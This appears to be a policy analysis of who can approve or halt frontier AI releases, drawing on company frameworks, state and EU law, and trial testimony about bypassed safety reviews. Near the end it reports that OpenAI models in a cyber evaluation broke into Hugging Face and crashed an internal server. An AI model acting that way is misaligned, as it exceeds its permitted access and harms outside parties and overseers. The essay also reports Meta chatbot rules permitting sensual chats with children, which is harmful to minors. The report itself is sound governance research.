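Meta announced the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. The framework covers catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Staff test the model, add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. Then "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" decides whether to request more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model.

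At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer apparently both have to approve a model, so either can hold it back. If the "or" in Meta's rule means that either of its two officers can approve a model alone, neither has a veto, because the launch team can go to the other officer after one refuses.

A later passage of the same framework, however, makes the director responsible for carrying out risk assessments and related deployments "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". This suggests that the Chief AI Officer can stop any release and that the director can't approve one alone. Perhaps the director handles routine releases on the chief's behalf, which would reconcile the two passages, but Meta doesn't explain. Either way, the Chief AI Officer supervises the director and could presumably override a refusal.

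The director has more influence earlier in the process. The Chief AI Officer and the director jointly assign each model a risk threshold, based on tests of the model without its safeguards. The threshold determines which security measures Meta must install before it can consider deployment, so a director who insists on a higher threshold could delay a launch without refusing it. Meta has not published a rule for what happens if the two disagree.

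Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to his Meta biography. He therefore judges his own lab's work. Critics object to Anthropic's choice of a chief science officer as RSO for the same reason, but the objection is stronger at Meta, where a second signature may not be necessary. Employees who think Meta has broken the framework can report it confidentially, but the reports go to an internal governance team, the director and Wang.

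Under Meta's framework, lawyers and policy staff have no role in the final decision, but they "could" take part in the risk assessment, along with engineers, product managers and others. Meta also requires a risk review for new launches across the company. That review might amount to another veto, but the framework doesn't specify who runs it or whether it can stop a model that Wang has approved.

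Meta does promise unusually useful disclosures. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced that Meta's reports on new models will include the reasons for deploying them, and the company's framework adds that the reports will describe the internal processes behind the recommendation to deploy. If Meta fulfils that promise literally, readers could eventually learn which of the two officers approved a particular model.

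### Unnamed executives at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the same title as OpenAI's document but is more direct about who decides. The "Executive Officers" responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, "will make the final decision" on a recommendation to deploy. Microsoft doesn't name these officers or say how many there are, so it's unclear whether one officer's refusal would block a deployment. The right to delegate also makes decisions hard to trace, as it does at OpenAI.

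Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any update to the company's practices under the framework, so is probably one of the Executive Officers, though the text doesn't confirm this. The group could also include lawyers and policy staff.

The recommendation must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The argument about benefits lets product staff influence a safety decision, since they know best what customers would gain. Executives who lack information may rubber-stamp the recommendation, but Microsoft at least requires them to judge whether the people who made it tried in good faith to find out what the model can do.

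Under its framework, Microsoft will also pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, regardless of what competitors do, until its methods improve. Anthropic now promises a delay only in certain competitive situations. Microsoft's framework doesn't specify who decides that a risk can't be sufficiently reduced. For two of its five tracked dangers, loss of control and harmful manipulation, Microsoft hasn't yet set the thresholds that would show when a model is too risky.

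Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from early 2025, is the only one of the five that explicitly requires test results showing a dangerous model to go to a lawyer. When a model exceeds a threshold, the team that tested it must report to "senior leadership", with the report addressed to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and "legal counsel". Senior leadership approves the safeguards and reviews the evidence that they work "as part of a go/no-go decision".

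The wording doesn't make clear whether those three recipients are the senior leadership that decides. If they are, a lawyer helps make the decision, and so does the executive whose team built the model. If not, the lawyer only gets a copy. Amazon's safety testers clearly report and don't decide. The procedure doesn't guarantee that a lawyer hears about a model that falls just below the threshold.

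### Google DeepMind and xAI

On paper, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives a governance function a strong veto. Once a model has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds, external deployment happens "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". The launch team has to ask for approval and cannot release the model until it is granted. At the thresholds for automated AI research and for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), the same rule also applies to high-risk uses inside Google.

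But the "appropriate governance function" could be a group of safety researchers, a committee that includes lawyers, or a few executives. The framework also gives this body wide discretion. It can consider what other public models already do, and the stated aim is "balancing safety with innovation". Under the framework, a model that reaches no threshold is automatically counted as an acceptable risk.

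Google mentions lawyers only in a sentence about governance that refers to "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures". An outsider can infer that a lawyer who objects can take the matter to someone more senior, but not who that is or whether the launch stops in the meantime. Google added this governance section in April 2026. Frontier Risk's commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the update overall but called the new section "thin" and noted how little outside accountability the framework provides.

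xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on June 30. Under it, xAI goes ahead with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", a phrase that avoids mentioning who determines it. Elsewhere the company refers to "the final decision" and again leaves out the decider. It assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, without giving their titles or a right to block a launch. It may also shut a system down temporarily if leaving it running would make harm more likely, but this power has no named holder either.

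xAI's two-sentence governance section provides for "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to check that the staff who manage risk follow the framework. This makes xAI's lawyers auditors of the process, much like OpenAI's.

| Company | Who approves a release | Safety staff | Legal and policy staff | What the text leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | The director may be able to approve alone | May join the risk assessment | Whether one officer's refusal stops a model |
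| Microsoft | Executive Officers or their delegates | Not specified | Not specified | Who the officers are and whether one can refuse alone |
| Amazon | "Senior leadership" | Testers report results | A lawyer receives reports on models over a threshold | Whether the lawyer helps decide |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate governance function" | Carry out reviews | Carry out reviews | Who belongs to the body |
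| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Review compliance with the framework | Almost everything about the decision |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. None is Chinese, but the list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so such policies aren't limited to American companies.

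### What California requires companies to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. A model below the computing threshold isn't a "frontier model" under the law, however capable it is.

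Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics the framework must cover, two of which concern the release decision. One is how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. The other is how it sets up "internal governance practices" to make sure staff carry out the framework. A company can describe both without giving anyone's name or title.

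It must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how outside evaluators were involved and the other steps the company took under its framework. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the original for five years, so investigators could still see the redacted passages.

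Under *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A company can incur them by failing to publish a required document or report a serious incident, by making a materially false statement, or by breaking its own framework. Legislators had earlier proposed a maximum of $10 million. They also removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosures, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state's Office of Emergency Services now gets confidential summaries, normally every three months.

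For example, suppose a company's head of safety objects to a launch in writing and the chief executive releases the model anyway. The public gets the test summary, but the law doesn't require the company to mention the objection. If the chief executive cancels the model before any customer gets it, the company doesn't have to publish a report. The Office of Emergency Services might learn something from a summary about internal use, but the state's public records law doesn't apply to that summary.

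SB 53 makes the company's directors more likely to hear about the objection. It requires an anonymous channel through which employees who work on serious safety incidents can report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This is especially useful at Meta, whose own planned procedure sends reports to the two people who approve releases. But a quarter is long compared with a launch schedule, and a report doesn't pause a release.

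### Does the law encourage vague rules?

SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, which gives the lawyers who review it a reason to keep it vague. If Meta publishes a rule that the Chief AI Officer must approve a model, and someone releases one without his approval, Meta has broken its framework and may owe a penalty. xAI would find it hard to break a rule that requires only that "governance practices" exist. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), an earlier version, stated that it complied with California's law.

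There's no direct evidence that lawyers removed names from any of these documents for this reason, and Meta published its two job titles after the law took effect. But the updates at other companies are consistent with that worry. When Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, it cited the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. The changes it listed included new risk categories, a scope aligned with those regulations and different update schedules. None of the specific changes concerned who approves a release, although the list ended with unspecified edits "for clarity and transparency". Google's new governance section also has more about procedure than about people.

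New York may soon have a regulator able to demand more detail. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the original lacked "adequate specificity". She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

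Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish frameworks detailing their internal governance and report safety incidents within 72 hours. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Hochul announced in December 2025 that the maximum penalties would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

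The bigger difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, which the law firm Wiley describes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the office interprets "internal governance" to include who approves a release, companies may have to publish that information, which they now leave out. The office could instead accept the kind of language that Google and xAI use.

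### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. METR (2025) quotes this phrase in a template based mainly on the code. The template includes a process for deciding whether to proceed with development, release or use. Staff compare the measured risks with risk tiers and check the safeguards against them.

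The code goes further than SB 53 on internal responsibility. Signatories commit to defining who is responsible for managing severe risks "across all levels of the organisation", including who oversees the work and who checks it. Google's framework repeats that phrase almost exactly, and xAI's "risk owners" resemble the people responsible for managing each risk under the code. A company that follows the code should therefore have an internal document that assigns these jobs, even if the public version leaves them out.

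The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, may see such documents, but the public has to rely on what the companies choose to release. So a European official may know who approved a model at OpenAI when OpenAI's customers don't. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), the AI Office "publishes nothing" about whether it has used its powers.

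### Governments that can stop a release

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules for such models. No executive can override the Commission's formal authority, although a court could.

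The Commission's power is a weaker veto than an approval requirement, because a company doesn't have to wait for permission before a launch. If officials do nothing, the model stays available. By the time they act, customers may have used it for months, and if the weights have been published, an order can't recall them.

The Commission's power to recall models also applies only to those on the European market, so it couldn't recall a dangerous model that a company runs only internally. OpenAI says the model behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was internal and had never been put on the market. According to The Next Web, it's unsettled whether even the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies in that case.

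California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the law gives no official the power to approve a model in advance or order it off the market. Attorneys general used their authority over charities to obtain the 2025 agreements that strengthened the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, but those agreements bind only OpenAI. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a model's shutdown after certain incidents, but not block its launch. The bill was still in committee in early September 2026.

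### Governments that can only ask

In June 2026 the US federal government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which shows that a government can influence a launch without a law that lets it forbid one. By August the Trump administration was developing a process to evaluate models before release and had briefed selected companies on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Companies still didn't know how long a review would take, who would have access to the models, or what would count as enough of a national risk. Those details determine whether a review is a veto. If officials have 30 days to comment and the company may release the model afterward, they can delay the launch but can't stop it.

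A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra. The company described the slowdown as its own decision under its safety framework, and nothing in the official's account suggests that the government ordered it.

A government could also ask a company to stop research long before there is a model to release. If a security agency asked a lab to pause work on a sensitive subject, and no law backed the request, the lab could continue the work but restrict access to its findings. An outsider might see that outcome without learning who inside the lab chose it.

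### What lawyers and policy staff gain

SB 53 gives a company's lawyers a practical way to delay a launch. The company has to publish its report on a new model by launch day, and the report can't be materially false. A lawyer who thinks the summary of test results is misleading can refuse to clear it, and the launch team then needs either a better report or someone willing to overrule the lawyer. The law exempts false statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, but a written warning from the company's own lawyer would probably weaken that defence.

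The chief executive can still overrule the lawyer, and in California this may cost little. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million maximum for one violation is less than an hour's revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover is $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. One bad launch could involve several violations in California, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. Still, the lawyer can warn the chief executive of a much larger fine in the EU.

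Lawyers also gain influence because few other people can judge whether a regulator will act. A chief executive who doesn't understand the AI Act has good reason to follow the lawyer's recommendation. This can help safety staff, whose concerns about a model may get more attention once a lawyer describes them as a possible breach. It helps less when no rule covers the danger.

Policy staff gain more influence over releases when a government makes a request instead of passing a law. A request from the White House gives lawyers no statute to interpret, so the company has to judge how serious the officials are, what else they might do if it refuses, and whether a smaller concession would satisfy them. Policy staff are best placed to make these judgments because they talk to those officials every week. They can also influence what the officials ask for by how they describe the company's plans.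 If the government wants to approve customers one by one, policy staff may end up negotiating the launch schedule.

Both groups' influence can be limited to certain markets. If a lawyer objects because of the AI Act, the company can still launch in the United States on the product team's date and delay only the European release.

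## Checking the rules against testimony and internal records

The best evidence about who can stop a release at OpenAI comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. One former executive testified that Sam Altman had wrongly cited the company's lawyers as a reason to skip a safety review. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has the formal power to halt a release, testified that the committee had twice asked for a delay and met no resistance. The evidence on Google and Meta is thinner, but at both companies staff reportedly raised objections that someone more senior set aside.

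### How to test a written rule

If a written rule requires a safety board to review every model, then every model should have a review dated before its launch. A launch without one shows that somebody could skip the rule, and the next step is to find out who skipped it and whether anyone objected.

Launches that everybody wanted reveal little about who holds the veto, because a reviewer would have approved them with or without one. The useful cases are disagreements over whether to ship that left a record of what each side did. Companies have little reason to publish such records, so most come out through lawsuits and leaks.

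As a default, the evidence ranks like this:

1. Sworn testimony. A witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury, and the other side's lawyers can ask questions. The weakness is memory, since the events may be years old.
2. Internal documents. Their authors usually weren't thinking about a court, and the dates and wording don't fade. But outsiders often see only fragments that one side selected, with nobody to explain them.
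3. Named interviews. The speaker risks their reputation, but nobody cross-examines them.
4. Anonymous reports. The journalist knows who the source is, while the reader can't judge whether that person was in the room or has a grudge.

The preference for sworn testimony has many exceptions. A dated email is better evidence than a hazy recollection under oath, and an unsworn participant may know more than a sworn witness who heard the story later. A company's admission that it skipped a review is also easier to believe than a denial, because the admission hurts the company.

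### The alleged exemption from review

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying the charity's mission to enrich themselves. Musk's lawyers brought up safety reviews mainly to show that Altman was dishonest, and chose their witnesses for that purpose.

Their most important witness on releases was Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. On May 6, the court saw a video of her deposition (sworn questioning before the trial). *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that, according to Murati, Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which then reviewed OpenAI's models before deployment. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling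 the truth, she said no.

Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

In this case the review happened because an executive doubted what her boss, the chief executive, told her, knew whom to ask, and was senior enough to send the model to the board anyway. A less senior employee might have believed the chief executive.

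If Altman did cite the legal department, he presumably expected Murati to accept its opinion as a good reason to skip a safety review. That would give the lawyers some authority over which models got reviewed, but only the authority to exempt them. Nothing in Murati's account suggests that Kwon could have stopped the launch, or tried to. She didn't need him to forbid anything, because she used her own position once he failed to confirm the exemption.

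### How many witnesses is that?

Several other people gave evidence that seems to support Murati, but most of it probably isn't independent of her.

Tasha McCauley, a former board member, also testified in a deposition that Altman had wrongly cited the legal department, and she identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Her testimony is good evidence of what the board believed when it fired Altman in November 2023, but weaker evidence of what he said to Murati, because on Murati's account McCauley had no part in that conversation.

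Before Altman's firing, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he confirmed that he had included screenshots in the memo. Murati had supplied screenshots for it, so where the memo agrees with her account, the two may not be independent evidence.

Helen Toner, another former director, said the board worried that Altman was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get people to do what he wanted, according to a Business Insider report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. This broader pattern fits Murati's account but doesn't prove it.

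Murati's evidence establishes that Altman's and Kwon's accounts differed, but not whether Altman knew that his was wrong. He may have innocently misunderstood an ambiguous remark from a lawyer, hearing what he wanted to hear. Kwon's own account under oath would help much more, as would a message in which Altman made the statement.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified as an expert witness on how nonprofit boards should behave. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board can't accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. But Murati had testified that the model did go to the DSB. Schizer's answer is a reasonable opinion about a hypothetical case,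 but it isn't evidence that the model was released without review. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, warned the jury that lawyers' questions weren't facts.

Murati's motives give reasons both to doubt her account and to trust it. She left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, but she had also criticised the board for firing Altman and wanted him back. She described her complaint as "completely management related". She wanted Altman to stop undermining her ability to do her job, and wasn't arguing that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous.

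### The Deployment Safety Board's record

In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk a plan for an AI lab in which "safety should be a first-class requirement", according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits (2026). By the GPT-4 period, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, was responsible for checking models before release. At least three episodes show how it worked in practice.

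The earliest two date from around the end of 2022. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that a version of GPT-4 had been deployed in India through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, before the DSB had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, had already told the New York Times about the deployment (Roose, 2024, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*). Microsoft at first denied his account, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4. Microsoft said the DSB hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

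Microsoft's admission was not given under oath, but it is probably the strongest piece of evidence about the DSB, because the company had first said the opposite and the correction made it look worse. The admission also shows that a partner, as well as a chief executive, could bypass a review body. No rule inside OpenAI could fully prevent this, because Microsoft had access to the model and a search engine to put it in. The DSB approved the tests afterwards, when refusing would have meant a withdrawal.

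Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reported the other early episode, in which Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the DSB had approved only one. This is journalism, not testimony, and the account probably comes from people on the board's side of the dispute. If the account is right, Toner sought confirmation of the chief executive's claim on the board's behalf, roughly as Murati later did for GPT-4 Turbo.

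The third episode is GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, about a year after the tests in India. The two are very likely separate events, because Murati sent GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB, while the model in the Indian tests went out without a review. Some coverage of the trial confuses them. Business Insider reported McCauley as saying that Altman had tried to exempt GPT-4 Turbo from review "before its launch in India". The same article mentions Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 as a different complaint.

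None of these accounts describes the DSB refusing a release. The board could influence only the launches that someone brought to it, and its methods were still developing. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, reported Toner's testimony that the methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. They also reported that she compared building AI models to alchemy, because nobody had a clear-cut way to test for safety. Even a timely review might have missed a serious problem.

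OpenAI's directors had authority over both Altman and the DSB, but they had a similar problem. Toner learned that ChatGPT was out from screenshots on Twitter, and wasn't surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the entire board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication. The directors could dismiss Altman, and did a year later, but they couldn't have stopped a launch they hadn't heard about.

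### Two requests for delay

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified for OpenAI on May 12. He had joined the board in August 2024, long after these events. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticises OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony from the trial transcript. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On "many other" occasions, its requests for information or more data before a final review had also ended up delaying a model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) separately reported the two formal requests.

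Kolter's testimony is much better evidence than a clause in an agreement, because he spoke under oath about decisions he had taken part in. He had some interest in presenting the committee as effective, but his critics accept his account. Not For Private Gain marks OpenAI as compliant on the committee's power to halt releases and cites Kolter's testimony as the reason.

Under OpenAI's published rules, a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. Kolter's mention of a "final review" implies that, for some models at least, the launch waits until the committee has finished. If so, OpenAI's practice is safer than its rules, but it may also be easier to change, because nobody outside the company would know that the reviews had stopped.

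The delays caused by questions may matter more than the two formal requests. A committee member who asks for another week of test results can delay a launch without having to accuse anyone of recklessness or defend a decision to overrule the chief executive. Someone without a formal veto could do the same, provided that the company won't ship while a question is open. The delay lasts only until the staff answer the question.

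OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to judge how much the "no pushback" proves. Kolter's published answers don't identify the models or explain the delays. If the committee held back a major release for a month while a competitor launched, and the executives accepted it, that is strong evidence of a working veto. If it asked for three more days on a minor model, the executives may have agreed because the delay hardly mattered to them. Kolter also spoke of requests, and a granted request doesn't show whether the committee could impose a delay that management opposed.

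The trial testimony also covered the committee's resources. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Kolter confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. There's no public sign that any of them work for the SSC.

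Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the episode shows that many decisions may never reach a committee. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. Staff patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. Whether anyone told the SSC before the break-in isn't public. If no one did, the committee had no influence over the test, even if its record on releases is good. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to disclose whether the committee was told, and when and how it has delayed models.

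### OpenAI's answers and the verdict

Altman testified on the same day as Kolter. He said of the board that fired him, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and added that he felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. When Molo raised the accusations from Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, Altman disputed how Molo characterised Sutskever's and asked to see the testimony. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Molo asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman answered, "I have heard people say that." He told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

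These answers are about Altman's character. In the coverage by KTVU, Bloomberg and Axios, he doesn't give his own version of the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo and answers Murati's detailed account with only a general denial. That favours Murati, though a fuller transcript might contain a more specific reply.

OpenAI's broader defence was that it takes safety seriously and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. Kolter testified that, in his experience, OpenAI hadn't put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there work on safety. By contrast, Campbell had said that during her years at OpenAI the company became more focused on products and closed both of its long-term safety teams, including hers. About half of her team left the company. Kolter replied that other teams now do some of the long-term safety research.

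Both could be right, because a company can employ more safety staff in total but fewer who work on distant risks. Neither headcount shows who can stop a launch. Campbell's testimony is more believable because she also said that xAI's approach to safety was probably inferior to OpenAI's, which counted against the side that called her.

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

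That ended the case in OpenAI's favour without deciding whether Altman misled Murati, whether anyone bypassed the DSB, or whether the SSC's power is real. Even a verdict on the merits might have left those questions open, because Musk's claims were about a charity's money and mission. Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The verdict therefore doesn't clear Altman or confirm Murati's testimony.

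### A changed risk assessment at Google

Google released its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. The following month, Grant and Weise reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the launch, recommending against it in their risk assessment. They worked for Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed AI products against Google's principles. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

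Gennai disagreed under her own name. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead. She told Bloomberg (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Alba and Love, 2023) that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

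By the ranking above, this is weaker evidence than anything Murati or Kolter said. The sources against Gennai are anonymous, and nobody testified. The two versions of the document aren't public, so a reader can't tell whether she softened a sound warning or improved a careless one.

But both accounts agree that the reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready, their manager edited what they wrote, and a group of executives that included product leaders then made the decision. The reviewers could at best advise on the launch, not veto it. In Gennai's account, they had no say in whether to launch because Bard was labeled an "experiment", and companies can attach that label to almost any new product.

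The edit also affects who can be held responsible. If the executives never saw the recommendation, they didn't override anyone, and each of them could honestly say that the reviewers had raised no objection to the launch. Gennai would then have had real authority over the outcome, whatever her formal role.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*. It described an internal document of more than 200 pages on what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. One passage allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

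Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Most evidence about releases leaves out the lawyers and policy staff, so a document that lists them as approvers is unusual. But the list doesn't show whether each group could have refused and chose not to, whether someone objected, lost the argument and signed anyway, or whether several busy people approved a very long document without reading that passage closely, each assuming that another group had checked it. Review by lawyers, policy staff and an ethicist didn't keep the passage out, while questions from a journalist led to its removal within weeks.

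Later evidence linked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, more closely to these decisions. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages filed in a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general had brought against Meta over child safety on its platforms. Safety staff had objected in early 2024 to plans for romantic AI companions. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than his staff had proposed. In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, saying the decision was Zuckerberg's.

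Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents. It pointed out that, in the same records, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers and stop adults from engaging romantically with companions that pose as minors. That is a fair objection to any claim that he wanted no limits, but it doesn't contradict the message about parental controls.

The filings are useful because they are internal documents from the time, but they mostly record what employees said Zuckerberg had decided. They don't show that he read or approved the passage about sensual conversations with children. The message about parental controls has the same weakness as Altman's alleged statement about the lawyers, since in both cases someone ended an argument by citing a person who wasn't in the conversation. Murati checked the claim at OpenAI, but the Meta employee's message doesn't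 indicate that anyone asked Zuckerberg.

If the messages are accurate, though, the safety staff's objections reached the chief executive, who sided with the product leaders, so the product leaders didn't need their own veto over safety measures.

### What responsible-AI staff tell researchers

Lawsuits and leaks reveal dramatic cases, which may not be typical. Researchers have also interviewed the people whose job is to make AI products more ethical, usually granting them anonymity.

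Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 technology workers who tried to build ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches. Their concerns were hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for their work. They would have had less need to persuade anyone if they had held a veto. They also took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

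For an earlier study, *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described employers that responded to ethical problems only after bad press or under pressure from regulators. Meta likewise changed its rules after Reuters called. This pattern gives safety staff a reason to describe their concerns as legal or public relations problems, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell afterwards what the original objection was.

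For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked 16 practitioners what had led companies to take responsible AI more seriously. The answers were mixed and complicated, and none identified a reliable method.

Engineers, like specialists, can lack power. In *It's About Power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns in software work. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns because of job insecurity and their employers' incentives.

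These studies help explain how objections fail, but they don't show how many responsible-AI staff could block a launch. The samples are small, people with frustrating jobs may be more willing to be interviewed, and the interviewees worked on a wide range of products, many of them far less risky than a frontier model. All four studies also predate California's SB 53, whose reporting channel probably makes it easier for some of these employees to be heard, at least about catastrophic risk. A fairness specialist who thinks a hiring tool treats older applicants badly would still have to persuade the product team.

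## Classifying a withdrawn or delayed release

Few stopped releases reach court, so outsiders usually rely on news reports that describe several objections to a release and the decision to stop it. Recording the same facts about every case and grading the evidence for each fact separately is safer than crediting whoever objected loudest, though many cases will still be undetermined.

OpenAI indefinitely postponed its planned adult mode for ChatGPT in March 2026 after outside advisers, employees and investors objected, but nobody has reported who made the decision.

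### What to record

1. What the company stopped, and at what stage. A hold comes before general release and a withdrawal comes after it. If a company delays the same launch three times, treat that as three decisions, because different people may have made them for different reasons.
2. Who objected first, on what date, and whether they wanted the release stopped or only changed.
3. Who decided. Leave this blank unless there is evidence about the decision itself.
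4. Who announced it.
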